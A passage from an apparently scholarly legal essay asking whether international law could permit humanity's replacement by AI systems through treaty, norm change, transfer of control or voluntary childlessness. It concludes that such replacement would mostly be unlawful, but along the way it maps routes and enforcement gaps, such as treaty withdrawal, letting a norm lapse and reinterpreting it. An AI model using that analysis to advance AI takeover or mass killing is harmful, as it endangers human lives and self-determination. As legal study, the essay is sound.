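Three permanent members of the Council have resisted the idea, and the Commission records their objections in a footnote. The United States cautioned against "general pronouncements" about how peremptory norms relate to obligations under Article 103. The United Kingdom said that no State practice supported a right to refuse a binding resolution by asserting that it breached such a norm. Russia also denied that there was any practice, and feared that a misreading of the conclusion would undermine the Council's work. The footnote also lists States on the other side, including Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Qatar and the Nordic countries. Bulgaria took a position in between. The UN General Assembly's record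 shows that its delegate acknowledged the Commission's approach but was concerned about what it might mean for future binding acts.

The objectors are right that the practice is thin. Lauterpacht wrote a separate opinion, and the courts in Kadi and Nada did not find that a resolution had breached a peremptory norm. But none of the three governments claimed that the Council could order genocide. The British and Russian objections concern who decides whether a resolution is void. If any government may do so, the Council's sanctions will bind only those who agree with them. The Commission partly accepted this concern, since its commentary warns States not to use Conclusion 16 to justify repudiating resolutions unilaterally. The concern has much less force when a resolution expressly orders mass killing, because the conflict would be clear without creative interpretation.

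A Security Council resolution could not excuse States for replacing their populations, even if it permitted replacement without requiring it. A peremptory norm ranks above the Council's decisions, whether they permit or require conduct, so States would need an excuse from some other part of the law. Supporters might argue that a permission is different because Conclusion 16 refers only to *obligations*, and the Council has given permissions before, as when it permitted States in 1990 to use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. But the norm's higher rank defeats a permission too.

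### Consent between States

The obvious excuse is consent. Under Article 20 of the Commission's 2001 articles on State responsibility, if one State validly consents to another's act, the act is not wrongful towards the consenting State as long as it stays within the limits of the consent. Governments rely on this rule every day, for instance when they let foreign aircraft cross their airspace or foreign police question a witness.

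The consent must be genuine, and the government must actually have expressed it. Fraud, corruption or coercion can make it invalid. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, it claimed that Austria had agreed. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Austria had not, and that any agreement would have been coerced. Consent also affects only the State that gives it. When Austria and Germany planned a customs union in 1931, Austria's agreement could not release Germany from its promise to other countries to respect Austrian independence.

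For most plans to replace a population, that last point would defeat the excuse, because the prohibition of genocide is an obligation *erga omnes*. The imagined treaty is designed to avoid this objection by having every State consent. On the wording of Article 20 alone, the killing would then not be wrongful toward any State.

Under Article 26 of the International Law Commission's articles on State responsibility, neither consent nor any other circumstance the articles accept as an excuse can justify a breach of a peremptory norm. The Commission explains in its commentary that "One State cannot dispense another from the obligation to comply with a peremptory norm", even by treaty, and gives genocide and torture as examples. It repeated the rule in Conclusion 18 of its conclusions on peremptory norms.

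Article 26 also excludes the plea of necessity, under which a State may sometimes break a rule when that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. Supporters of replacement might otherwise argue that a dying planet could not sustain human beings and that only AI successors could preserve civilization. In 2015 an arbitration tribunal relied on Article 26 when it rejected Zimbabwe's plea of necessity for taking farms in a racially discriminatory way. Retaliation is no excuse either, and the Commission notes that one genocide cannot justify another.

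The prohibition of aggression is also peremptory, yet a State may invite foreign troops onto its territory. This is consistent with the rule that consent cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, because troops who come at the request of a lawful government, for a lawful purpose, are not committing aggression. Consent therefore helps determine whether the prohibited act has occurred, as it does in the definition of enforced sterilization.

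A treaty may provide for real invitations to foreign troops, but it cannot make an invasion lawful. This distinction mattered in 1979, when the Soviet Union sent its army into Afghanistan and claimed that the Afghan government had invited it, relying in part on a treaty of friendship between the two countries. Roberts Owen, the State Department's legal adviser, wrote in a memorandum that the Commission cites that the treaty would be void if it did support such an intervention.

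The definitions of genocide and extermination make no exception for a State's consent. If a government invites a foreign army to kill its citizens, the invitation may allow the soldiers to enter the country lawfully, but it has no effect on whether the killing is lawful.

The answer is different for the other test cases. For imposed childlessness, only the consent of the people concerned matters, and governments could not give it for them by treaty. A treaty that promoted free access to contraception would not conflict with any norm on the Commission's list. The validity of a treaty on transferring control to AI systems would depend on self-determination. States could probably agree to respect a revocable transfer that each people had freely chosen. If the treaty made AI rule permanent, and self-determination forbids that, the entire treaty would be void under Conclusion 11, including any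 useful safety provisions.

### Leaving the treaties

Governments might prefer to leave the Genocide Convention before replacement begins. Under Article XIV, the Convention runs in five-year periods, and a party can leave only at the end of a period, with at least six months' notice. The current period ends in January 2031, so a State that gave notice in 2027 would have to wait more than three years. If withdrawals left fewer than sixteen parties, the Convention would cease to be in force.

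The prohibition would still bind a State that left a treaty containing it. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty does not release a State from a duty that it also has under international law independently of the treaty. The International Court of Justice applied a similar principle when Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the Contra rebels. The United States had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Court held in 1984 that customary rules still apply when States have also written them into a treaty, and it went on to judge the case under custom. The International Law Commission draws on that case for Conclusion 13, under which a State cannot escape a peremptory norm by attaching a reservation to a treaty that contains it.

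Leaving the Genocide Convention would still have practical effects. Article IX lets parties take one another to the International Court of Justice, and a State that had left could neither bring nor face a new case under it. The State would also no longer be bound by the Convention's express duties to prevent and punish genocide and to extradite suspects. Customary law forbids States to commit genocide, but it is less certain how much it requires them to do about genocide by others.

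Withdrawal from the Rome Statute is quicker, taking effect one year after a State notifies the United Nations Secretary-General. Under Article 127, it does not affect cases that the International Criminal Court was already considering. The Philippines left in March 2019 while the Court's prosecutor was examining killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs. Philippine police arrested Duterte six years later, and the government sent him to The Hague, where prosecutors accused him of committing crimes against humanity while the Philippines was still a member.

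The Court could still prosecute killings committed after the withdrawal if the accused were nationals of a remaining member State, or if the Security Council referred the situation, as it did for Darfur in 2005. If every State withdrew, no members would be left to run the Court or pay for it.

National courts could still prosecute genocide without either treaty. Many countries have made genocide a crime in their own law, and some prosecute it wherever it happened. In 2021 a court in Frankfurt convicted an Iraqi member of Islamic State of genocide against the Yazidis in Iraq, which has never joined the Rome Statute. A parliament that supported replacement could repeal its law, but this would not protect officials permanently. Article 15 of the covenant on civil and political rights allows a later government to try someone for an act that was already criminal under general principles of law,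 even if national law permitted it at the time.

### Who would stop it

Under Conclusion 19, when one State seriously breaches a peremptory norm, other States must cooperate to end the breach by lawful means, must not recognize the resulting situation as lawful, and must not help to maintain it. A breach is serious if it is gross or systematic, and a replacement programme would be both. If a country killed its population and left AI systems in charge, other States could not accept those systems as its government or as the owners of the land, or supply equipment that kept them in power. They should, however, avoid harming any survivors. The International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that States should still recognize registrations of births, deaths and marriages in Namibia, although South Africa's rule there was illegal.

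Governments accept the duty not to recognize such situations more readily than the duty to act against them. In 2001 the Commission doubted whether the duty to cooperate was already part of customary law, but by 2022 it regarded the duty as established. In the debate that year, Algeria welcomed Conclusion 19. Japan agreed that States must cooperate to end aggression but left open what they must do about breaches of other peremptory norms, according to the UN General Assembly's record.

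A State that wanted a court to intervene would first need a basis for jurisdiction. A norm's peremptory character does not provide one, as Congo's case against Rwanda showed and the International Law Commission's commentary to Conclusion 21 confirms. Dire Tladi, who led the Commission's work, wanted peremptory norms to override some procedural rules, but he did not argue that they override the rule that a State must consent to jurisdiction. In his *Third report on peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2018), quoted by Orakhelashvili, he argued that the rules on immunity are more closely connected to the substance of peremptory norms than the consent rule is.

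Immunity could block claims in national courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. The Court reasoned that immunity determines only whether a court may hear a claim, so immunity cannot conflict with a rule on how States must behave. Orakhelashvili argues that the Commission has since refused to endorse this approach, and that no customary rule can grant immunity for breaches of peremptory norms.

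Tladi seems to claim too much. By his own account, he proposed that officials should have no such immunity for crimes under peremptory norms, but the Commission replaced the proposal with a clause that leaves the matter open. The proposal also concerned officials, while the 2012 judgment concerned a State, so the judgment would still count against relatives who sued a State over replacement.

Some States could, however, challenge the imagined treaty in a way that Congo could not challenge the Genocide Convention. Under Article 66 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a dispute about whether a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm may take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Congo tried to use this article, but the judges held that it did not apply to the Genocide Convention, which predates the Vienna Convention. It would apply to a new treaty, but only between States that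 have joined the Vienna Convention and accepted the article. The United States and France have not joined, and China joined with a reservation against Article 66.

A State can lose the right to challenge a treaty on some grounds, such as error or fraud, if it accepts the treaty after learning the facts. Under the Vienna Convention, conflict with a peremptory norm is not one of those grounds. A new government elected halfway through the programme could therefore argue that the treaty had always been void, even if its predecessors had praised it for years.

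The procedure in Conclusion 21 looks dangerously slow for such a government. A State that considers a treaty void should notify the others in writing and wait at least three months, unless the matter is especially urgent. If another State objects, they should try to settle the dispute peacefully. If they have not done so after twelve months and the objecting State offers to go to court, the first State should not act on its claim until the dispute is resolved. The Commission designed these steps to stop governments from escaping inconvenient treaties by declaring them void.

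The delay could not oblige anyone to go on killing. The procedure is only a recommendation, mass killing is plainly urgent, and the peremptory norm binds the State throughout. The imagined treaty also permits killing without requiring it, so a government could stop at once and argue about the treaty afterwards. The procedure would matter more to a government that wanted to make other governments stop, because they could continue the programme during the months of delay.

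The greatest weakness in enforcement is that almost only States can start a case. Any State may invoke a breach of a peremptory norm, but under the imagined treaty every government supports the breach. The General Assembly and the Security Council could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, but the same governments vote in both. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members could also veto a resolution to enforce a judgment.

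Individuals could also go to court. In Germany, general rules of international law are part of national law and rank above ordinary statutes, so a German could ask the courts to disregard the treaty. People in most of Europe could apply to the European Court of Human Rights, which can order a government not to act while it considers a case. Governments could prevent this by leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, which takes six months' notice. They could also disobey their own judges. The officials who carried out the killings would be committing crimes under international law, but they would have little reason to fear a trial unless one of the governments changed sides.

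## Whether States could change the peremptory norm itself

A treaty that authorizes genocide is void even if every State signs it, but Article 53 of the Vienna Convention lets States change the prohibition itself through a later norm of "the same character". If States created such a norm, killing people to make room for AI systems could become lawful even in countries whose governments opposed the change.

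The International Law Commission did not write a separate test for modifying a peremptory norm. In its commentary, it accepts that modification is possible in principle but calls the threshold "very high". The modifying norm must itself be peremptory, so it would have to meet the criteria the Commission set for all peremptory norms.

### What the new norm would need

To create a norm that allows a State to kill its people and replace them with AI systems if the people have consented, governments would need a rule of general international law, meaning one that applies equally to every State. Under Conclusion 5, such a rule is usually a custom. It can also come from a treaty or a general principle of law, although the Commission found little practice to support either.

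States would also have to recognize the rule as peremptory, which Conclusion 6 distinguishes from accepting it as law. Governments accept that a coastal State controls fishing up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, but two neighbours may agree to let each other's boats in. With a peremptory norm, States must believe that no such agreement can set the rule aside. Anyone who claims that they believe this needs evidence, such as official statements, constitutions, legislation, court decisions or United Nations resolutions.

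Conclusion 7 requires this recognition from "a very large and representative majority" of States. At the Vienna conference in 1968, the chairman of the drafting committee explained that "as a whole" in Article 53 did not mean every State. A simple majority is too small, however, and the Commission also requires support from different regions, legal systems and cultures. In 2001 an American appeals court considered whether the death penalty violated a peremptory norm and found that only 61 countries, about 32 per cent, had completely abolished it, which was far too few. No government is known to favour killing its own people to make room for AI, so an exception for replacement would start with much less support.

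The views of people and organizations do not in themselves count toward establishing a peremptory norm. In 1982 the Commission considered removing the words "of States" from the definition in another draft, but decided that only States could establish peremptory norms under the law as it stood. Canada suggested in 2016 that the Commission also consider recognition by international and non-governmental organizations, and the Commission again declined. It does accept that other actors can influence the values behind these norms, so a worldwide vote for replacement could at least pressure governments.

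Finally, the commentary to Conclusion 14 requires the practice, its acceptance as law and the recognition of its peremptory character to exist "at the same time". If governments accepted the new rule only as ordinary law and hoped to raise its rank later, the old prohibition would prevail over it.

Scholars disagree about how exceptional this threshold is. Tladi, in *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law* (2024), calls it "incredibly high". Kleinlein, in *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)* (2023), thinks it is high but not fundamentally different from the threshold for changing ordinary custom, which also requires widespread and representative support. The main extra requirement for custom is that this support must include the States most affected by the rule, which in the case of replacement would be all States.

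Mehrdad Payandeh's chapter *Modification of Peremptory Norms of General International Law* (2021) is the fullest study of the question. Payandeh regards resilience to change as inherent in these norms and, as Kleinlein reports, argues that nobody should lightly assume that one has changed. Kleinlein develops this into a presumption against change. He bases it on what the norms protect rather than their technical status, because a society does not often or quickly reverse its most basic rules. The presumption would be especially strong against an exception for replacement, which would remove protection from the people for whom the rule exists.

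### Unlawful practice

A custom needs practice, and the obvious practice here would be criminal, since the first government to replace its population would commit extermination and probably genocide. Conclusion 14 also prevents a conflicting custom from forming, so it is hard to see how States could ever have a rule to recognize as peremptory. Mahmoud Hmoud, a Jordanian member of the Commission, said on the record that he believed custom could not in practice modify a peremptory norm.

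The Commission removes the contradiction by requiring the new custom to be peremptory from the moment it forms, so that it never exists as an ordinary rule that the old norm could block. But some State would still have to act against the old norm before the new one existed.

Ordinary custom sometimes changes because a State breaks it and other States approve. In the Nicaragua case in 1986, the International Court of Justice accepted that a State's reliance on a new right might help to change the law if other States shared its view. Changing the law this way would be harder with genocide, because the new custom would need other States' approval, and Conclusion 19 forbids them to recognize the result as lawful.

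Supporters could reply that States can create practice without killing anyone, since legislation, diplomatic statements and votes in international organizations can all count as practice. Governments could therefore spend years declaring that consensual replacement ought to be lawful, and begin it only after the norm had changed. Since nobody would yet have breached the prohibition, the duty in Conclusion 19 would not apply. This reply is an inference from the Commission's rules, and no published source seems to apply it to genocide. On this reasoning the change is conceivable, but a rule based only on declarations would be easy to dispute.

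Kleinlein adds that conduct matters less when States raise an existing rule to peremptory rank, since Article 53 requires only acceptance and recognition. According to Payandeh, this gives States with little capacity to act more influence, and powerful States less, than they would have if conduct were decisive. The few countries that build the most capable AI systems could not create the norm simply by acting first.

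A treaty might be a neater way to change the norm. When the Commission drafted the law of treaties in 1966, it thought States would most probably change a peremptory norm through a general multilateral treaty. But Article 53 seems to void even a treaty meant to replace the norm. In 1976 the Greek jurist Christos Rozakis therefore called the requirement that the new norm have the same character "totally unrealistic". He argued that if a large majority of States join a treaty that contradicts the old norm, one must assume they meant to change it.

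Rozakis's argument works only if the treaty is an attempt to change the law for everyone. The replacement treaty that supporters might propose would let each *party* kill its own population, so it would be an attempt to derogate from the prohibition, however many States signed it. To modify the prohibition, the States would have to adopt a rule for all States and declare that no State may depart from it. Even then, the treaty alone would bind only its parties, so the rule would also have to be accepted as general international law.

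### A peremptory permission

The wording of Article 53 creates another obstacle, which no published source seems to have raised. The later norm must be one from which States cannot derogate, but States are free not to use a mere permission. If international law permitted governments to replace their populations, France and Germany could still promise each other never to do so. If the permission were peremptory, that promise would presumably be void, and it would be absurd for the law to stop two governments from agreeing to keep their people alive.

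Supporters could avoid this problem by narrowing the prohibition instead of creating a permission. The new norm might read, "No State may destroy a group, unless every member has freely consented." States could not derogate from the narrower prohibition, so it would have the same character as the old one. France and Germany could also keep their promise, because a stricter rule between two States does not authorize anything that the general rule forbids.

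The prohibition of the use of force already has this structure. A State may not attack another, but it may defend itself, and the Security Council may authorize force. Neither exception prevents the prohibition from being peremptory. (Some scholars think that only the prohibition of aggression has this rank, but the structure is the same for the purposes of this argument.)

The same prohibition also shows how difficult it is to add an exception later. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, several governments and scholars have argued that States may use force in self-defence against armed groups whose attacks no State directed. Others have claimed that States may now use force to stop atrocities without the Council's permission. Tladi doubts that either change has met even the normal requirements for new law, and he regards the prohibition's peremptory rank as a further obstacle. Both proposals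 have had powerful supporters, have been debated for decades, and have the stated purpose of protecting people from violence. An exception that allowed governments to kill people would have none of these advantages.

States would also have to change more than one norm to create an exception. If they changed only the prohibition of genocide, prosecutors could still charge extermination, and the basic rules of humanitarian law would still apply in wartime.

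Changing the norm would not legalize what had already happened. Under Article 53, a treaty's validity depends on the peremptory norms in force when it is concluded, so a replacement treaty that was void at that time would remain void, and States would have to conclude it again. The Genocide Convention would probably remain in force. A new peremptory norm terminates existing treaties that conflict with it, but a State could keep the Convention's stricter promise without violating a norm that merely contained an exception. The Convention's parties would therefore have to amend or leave it before they could use the exception. This is again an inference from the rules, which States have never tested in this way.

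### The States that object

Because Conclusion 7 does not require unanimity, most States could in theory change the prohibition over the objections of the rest. If 180 of the United Nations' 193 members recognized an exception for replacement, the other 13 might lose the right to call it genocide, and they could not opt out. A State can remain outside an ordinary customary rule by persistently objecting while the rule is forming, but Conclusion 14 rules this out for peremptory norms.

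France objected to this feature of peremptory norms from the beginning, and in 1969 it cast the only vote against the Vienna Convention. The French jurist Prosper Weil made the best-known version of the objection in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983). He thought that international law could serve States with very different beliefs only if it rested on their consent and treated its rules as equal in rank. He feared that once some rules ranked above others, a group of States could claim to be the "international community" and make law for everyone else.

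Weil's fear is reasonable, but the rules give objectors some protection. According to the Commission's commentary, persistent objections from several States may prevent a customary rule from becoming peremptory even if they are too few to stop the custom from forming. The Vienna conference records that Kleinlein cites include a suggestion that no "important element of the international community" should dissent. The requirement of a representative majority has much the same effect. If every African State opposed an exception for replacement, the remaining majority would not be representative, whatever its size.

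The protection is weaker for a single country. Neither India, with more than 1.4 billion people, nor Tuvalu, with about ten thousand, has a formal veto, although India's objection would surely carry more weight in a qualitative assessment. If only Tuvalu objected, the norm could probably still change. Whether its people were then at risk would depend on whose consent the exception required. An exception requiring each person's consent would still protect Tuvaluans who refused. If it required only the consent of humanity in general, a majority of States would have legalized killing people who had refused.

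The same rule has a good side, because a government that wants to commit genocide cannot escape the existing prohibition by objecting to it. Nobody who welcomes that result can consistently claim that peremptory norms should bind only the States that agree to them. The better objection to a majority's repeal of the genocide ban is what the repeal would allow governments to do to people. That objection would apply equally if all 193 States had voted in favour.

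### Letting the norm lapse

States might try to avoid the test for a new peremptory norm by withdrawing their recognition of the old one. The prohibition of genocide is peremptory because States recognize it as such. If they stopped, Kleinlein suggests, it might lose its peremptory status without a new peremptory norm replacing it. Genocide would still be illegal under custom and the Genocide Convention, but the prohibition would be an ordinary rule that States could set aside between themselves by treaty.

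Withdrawing recognition is potentially the most dangerous route, because it could require less support. If a peremptory norm needs recognition from a very large majority of States, a large minority might end its peremptory status by withdrawing theirs. Perhaps seventy States would be enough, though they could never achieve this by proposing a new norm. This argument about numbers is an inference from Kleinlein's suggestion, and he does not make it himself.

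The German jurist Stefan Kadelbach rejected this kind of change in 1992 as contrary to the clear wording of Article 53, under which only a later norm of the same character can modify a peremptory norm. Kleinlein replies that modifying a norm is perhaps not the same as extinguishing it. Kadelbach's reading seems better, because it would be strange if States needed a new peremptory norm to make a small exception to the prohibition of genocide but could end the prohibition's peremptory status without one.

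Governments could also leave the norm in place and change what it means. Kleinlein calls this "informal change", and Article 53 does not directly restrict it. His main example is torture. During the "War on Terror", American officials argued for a narrower definition of torture, which required more severe suffering and a more specific intent on the interrogator's part. They claimed that their methods fell outside the prohibition, not that it had ceased to be peremptory. The Justice Department withdrew its best-known memorandum on the subject in 2004, and the prohibition remains on the Commission's list, but Kleinlein still says it was in danger of erosion.

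Payandeh recommends interpreting peremptory norms conservatively, and suggests that the further a new reading departs from the old one, the stronger the evidence for it should be. On that approach, a reading of "genocide" that excluded killing people to make room for successors would need almost as much support as an express change to the norm. Genocide has a fairly precise definition, so a radical reinterpretation would be easy to recognize. Self-determination is more vulnerable because the General Assembly's list of the political statuses open to a people ends with "any other political status" that the people freely determines. States could gradually come to accept permanent government by AI as such a status, and it would be hard to say when they had changed the norm.

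### Why the prohibition binds

Article 53 describes how States can change a peremptory norm, but lawyers disagree about why such norms bind States at all, and some of their answers would rule out repeal. In the abstract of *A Fiduciary Theory of Jus Cogens*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2008) identify three established theories, based on State consent, natural law and international public order, and propose a fourth. Tladi explains in *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms* that the Commission did not choose between the theories because its task was to state and develop the law, not to settle theoretical debates.

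Repeal is easiest to justify if peremptory norms rest on State consent. The Soviet jurist Grigory Tunkin described them in 1971 as "rules which have been accepted either expressly by treaty or tacitly by custom". On this view, the prohibition of genocide binds States because they agreed to it, and they could agree to end it. The theory has trouble explaining why the prohibition also binds a State that never agreed, or why two States cannot withdraw their consent and make a different rule for themselves. Antonio de Luna, a Spanish member of the Commission, said in 1966 that States create peremptory norms "not as individuals but as organs of the international community". This explains why one or two States cannot escape the prohibition, but the community as a whole could still repeal it.

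Under natural law, by contrast, some norms bind because they are right, whatever governments think of them. Verdross's argument against immoral treaties belongs to this tradition, and so does the International Court of Justice's remark in 1951 that genocide is contrary to "moral law". In 2002 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights wrote that peremptory norms bind the international community "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence". It was considering the case of Michael Domingues, whom Nevada had sentenced to death for murders he committed at sixteen.

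Tladi notes that peremptory norms were immutable in the classical theory of natural law. If that theory is right, a unanimous vote of governments to allow genocide would be a joint violation of the law rather than a change to it. Tladi's first proposal to the Commission, in 2016, defined peremptory norms as those from which "no modification, derogation or abrogation is permitted", but the Commission kept the definition in Article 53. Some members still thought that States could not modify these norms.

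Article 53 expressly provides for the modification of peremptory norms, which is a serious problem for the natural-law view that States cannot change them. A natural lawyer could answer that States can change the legal rule but not the moral one behind it, so genocide would be legal but still wrong after repeal. That answer concedes that States can change the law. Natural law also does not settle whether the victims' consent matters. Someone who thinks that killing is wrong because it overrides the victim's will might accept an exception for willing victims, but the philosopher Hans Jonas, who believed in a duty to ensure that humanity exists, would not.

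The public order theory compares peremptory norms to the rules of national law that people cannot contract out of. Two companies may set their own prices, but they may not agree to bribe a judge, because the courts everyone depends on would stop working if such agreements were allowed. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2004, when it described peremptory norms as "indispensable to the existence of public international law". On this account, the prohibition of genocide would bind because States and peoples could not live together under a common law if some were free to exterminate others.

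A community can revise its public order as its needs change. The Commission accepts that the fundamental values behind peremptory norms "are not static and may evolve over time", and Tladi traces several of the norms to particular events, such as the atrocities of the Second World War and apartheid in South Africa. States could therefore adjust the prohibition of genocide, for example to cover political groups. It is much less clear that they could authorize the replacement of everyone. A State needs a population, so if all populations were gone, there would be no community of States for the order to serve. Supporters might say that AI successors would form a new community with its own laws, but the authority to revise an order for the community's benefit does not obviously include authority to end the community and pass the order to someone else. None of the theory's defenders seems to have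 considered this case.

### States as trustees

Criddle and Fox-Decent (2009), in *YJIL Symposium*, begin with Kant's account of why parents owe their child care: they brought it into the world without its consent, and it cannot survive without them. Criddle and Fox-Decent see the same structure whenever one party holds power over another's interests and the other cannot exercise that power. The powerful party is a fiduciary, like a trustee or guardian, and must use the power on the other's behalf. States hold such power over everyone subject to them, so the duty to respect peremptory norms is a condition of sovereignty, not a limit that other States impose from outside.

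The theory also includes a test for which norms are peremptory. Its criteria of form come from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and require, for instance, that a norm be general, public, clear and possible to obey. Its criteria of content require that the norm serve the people rather than officials, treat everyone even-handedly and respect their legitimate interests. Most human rights would meet these criteria, but a peremptory norm must also be indispensable either to everybody's equal and basic security or to the rule of law. The prohibition of genocide easily qualifies, because a State that annihilates its subjects cannot be securing a legal order for them.

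Criddle and Fox-Decent do not discuss repeal in this summary, but their theory seems to exclude it because, in their view, the duty arises from the State's power over its people and does not depend on what other States accept. If all 193 governments voted to repeal the norm, it would be like all the trustees in a country voting to release one another from their duties to their beneficiaries. The theory therefore conflicts with Article 53 in much the same way as natural law does, unless "modification" in that article means only improving the norm for the people it protects.

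A harder question for the theory, not addressed there, is whether the people themselves could release the State. English trust law suggests a possible answer. Since *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), the beneficiaries of a trust have been able to end it if they are all adults of sound mind, are together entitled to all of the property and agree unanimously. If some beneficiaries are children or not yet born, a court may approve a change for them, but generally only if it benefits them. Applied to a State, the rule would let a unanimous people dissolve its government, but not consent for their children. It also would not authorize the trustee to destroy the beneficiaries, because ending a trust gives them control of what the trustee held for them.

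Patrick O'Donnell, commenting on the symposium, doubted that the comparison with families would persuade followers of Locke, libertarians or philosophical anarchists, who do not think political authority resembles parental authority. John Dehn thought the comparison supported limits on how a State governs its own people but could not easily be extended to outsiders. His objection matters if one State sets out to replace the population of another, over which it may have had no authority before the attack. Criddle and Fox-Decent could answer that an army able to exterminate a population already has power over it, although that power looks more like a robber's than a trustee's.

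The theory has a similar gap for private actors. Criddle and Fox-Decent exclude piracy from the peremptory norms because its prohibition is aimed at private crews, not States. If a company developed AI systems and used them to kill people without government help, the company would not be a fiduciary in their sense. The State would still have a duty to protect its people, and the company's officers could still be guilty of genocide or extermination. But the theory applies rather well to transfer of control. If fiduciary duties come with sovereign power, AI systems that took over that power would presumably take on the duties too.

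### The sceptics

The American lawyer Anthony D'Amato doubted that any of these theories worked. In *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, It's Jus Cogens!* (1990), he mocked how easily a writer could declare a favourite rule peremptory and so give it "magical power", a phrase that Tladi quotes. D'Amato said that an adequate theory would have to explain what use a peremptory norm is, how it arises, and how international law can change it or get rid of it. More than thirty years later, the Commission has explained in detail how such norms arise, but has addressed only very briefly how they change.

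Alexander Orakhelashvili, the invited respondent at Opinio Juris' *YJIL Symposium* (2009) on Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory, dismisses the opposition to peremptory norms as having had little influence on the law. That is broadly right about what courts and governments have done, but it does not answer D'Amato's question about change, which remains open because States have had no occasion to settle it.

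If the sceptics were right that no norm is peremptory, genocide would still be illegal under the Genocide Convention and customary law, and neither D'Amato nor Weil argued that States should be able to permit it. But a replacement treaty would be much harder to challenge, because it would set aside only ordinary rules, and if every State signed, no State outside the agreement would remain with a right to complain. A sceptic who wanted to hold such a treaty invalid would need another reason why governments cannot bargain away the lives of their people, and that reason would serve much the same purpose as a peremptory norm.

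## A voluntary end to humanity and rules that protect the species

If everyone freely chose to have no children, humanity would end without a treaty, a vote or a crime. The last people would die of ordinary causes in the first half of the next century, and AI systems would remain. Consent does almost nothing to justify a plan to kill people, but it seems enough to justify this outcome.

### Why voluntary childlessness is lawful

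A voluntary end to humanity is neither genocide nor a crime against humanity, because nobody kills anyone or imposes anything. An opponent could not rely on the right to life, which protects people who exist. Even the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects life "in general, from the moment of conception", does not protect a child who was never conceived.

Human rights law protects the choice not to have children. Article 16(1)(e) of the 1979 United Nations convention on discrimination against women gives women and men the same right to decide "freely and responsibly" on the number and spacing of their children. The article does not specify whether the number can be zero, but the committee that monitors the convention wrote in 1994 that no spouse, parent, partner or government may limit a decision "to have children or not". In *Evans v. the United Kingdom* (2007), the European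 Court of Human Rights held that the right to private life covers the decision not to become a parent as well as the decision to become one. Natallie Evans lost that case, in which she sought to use embryos she had created with a former partner who had since withdrawn his consent.

Someone might argue that a decision to let humanity die out is not "responsible", but that word is a poor basis for a duty to reproduce because governments were using it by 1968, when many of them were worried about population growth.

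The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to make this choice. Les Knight, an American, started it in 1991 with the motto "May we live long and die out". Its supporters want to give the Earth's other species room to recover and have no particular interest in AI successors. In most countries their campaign is ordinary free speech. In November 2024, however, Russia banned "propaganda" for refusing to have children, with fines of up to five million roubles for organizations. The law restricts only advocacy, so Russians may still choose not to have children.

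*Endangering Humanity* (McKinnon 2017) considers what would follow if the Movement succeeded. Suppose most people stopped having children, and within a hundred years only a few pockets of parents kept the species going. Everyone would be less secure, but McKinnon, a political theorist, rejects the idea that the childless would have violated the others' right to security. That idea implies a duty to reproduce, which directly conflicts with a central liberty. The childless would also owe this duty partly to themselves, since they would be less secure too, and it is very doubtful that anyone can violate their own rights. She prefers to treat security as a public good, like clean air, to which individuals may have no personal right.

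Her moral argument also holds in law. A government that wanted more births could pay parents or build nurseries, but it could not lawfully compel anyone to have children. Romania tried to do so from 1966, when it banned most abortions and made contraceptives hard to get. A State that did the same today would violate the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women.

Voluntary childlessness is also unusually easy to reverse. Girls born this year could have children into the 2070s, so even a unanimous decision by today's adults would not be final for decades. This largely solves the problem of children's consent, because today's children would grow up and decide for themselves.

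They would, however, decide in a changed world. A woman of thirty in 2056 might find that the maternity wards had closed and that her child would have no classmates. The youngest people would also grow old with no one younger to nurse them, unless machines could do it. Their choices would be less free than their parents' were, but no one could be charged, because the pressure would come from many lawful decisions. The State would still owe them health care and social security, and a government that foresaw the decline would have to plan for it.

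### When pressure becomes imposition

A government that favoured AI successors would probably try to lower the birth rate. It might pay people not to have children, run campaigns or make life harder for parents, and at some point people would no longer be choosing freely whether to have children.

A signature does not prove that the signer chose freely. In 2001 A.S., a Hungarian Roma woman, arrived at a hospital bleeding heavily and needed a caesarean because her baby had died in the womb. She signed a form to which a doctor had added a barely legible handwritten request for sterilization, using the Latin term. The surgeons finished both operations within seventeen minutes of the ambulance's arrival. In 2006 the UN Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women found that Hungary had violated Article 16(1)(e) of the women's convention because she had not been in a position to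 make an informed decision.

Payments make it harder to judge whether people consented. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials had sterilization quotas to fill and offered people money to undergo the procedure. Some officials also withheld salaries, licences and ration cards from people who refused, and the police rounded up men in some villages. Doctors sterilized about eight million people in 1976–77. Many had accepted a payment, but this does not prove they consented, because refusing could have meant losing their wages.

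Courts have nevertheless allowed milder pressure. In *Javed v. State of Haryana* (2003), India's Supreme Court upheld a state law that barred people with more than two living children from village councils. The judges reasoned that the right to stand for election was created by statute, so the legislature could attach conditions to it. Governments at the 1994 population conference in Cairo preferred education and voluntary measures to incentives and penalties, but their non-binding programme did not rule out incentives.

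A useful test compares a person's position with what it would have been without the policy. A bonus for childless adults adds an option, whereas denying parents medical care removes one. The test is less reliable when people are desperate. A thousand dollars a year would be a small perk for a Norwegian but several times the average income in Burundi, and a government that had caused the poverty could hardly claim that people were free to refuse. Whether the choice can be reversed also matters. Someone paid each year for remaining childless can change her mind the next year, whereas someone who accepts a single payment for sterilization usually can't.

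A government might also make the offer to only one ethnic group. Even if each recipient accepted freely, the programme would probably be racial discrimination, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that nobody can waive the right to be free from it. An offer that people can safely refuse is probably not an "imposed" measure, so it would not be genocide, but it would be strong evidence of genocidal intent if the government later turned to force.

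### Declarations on future generations

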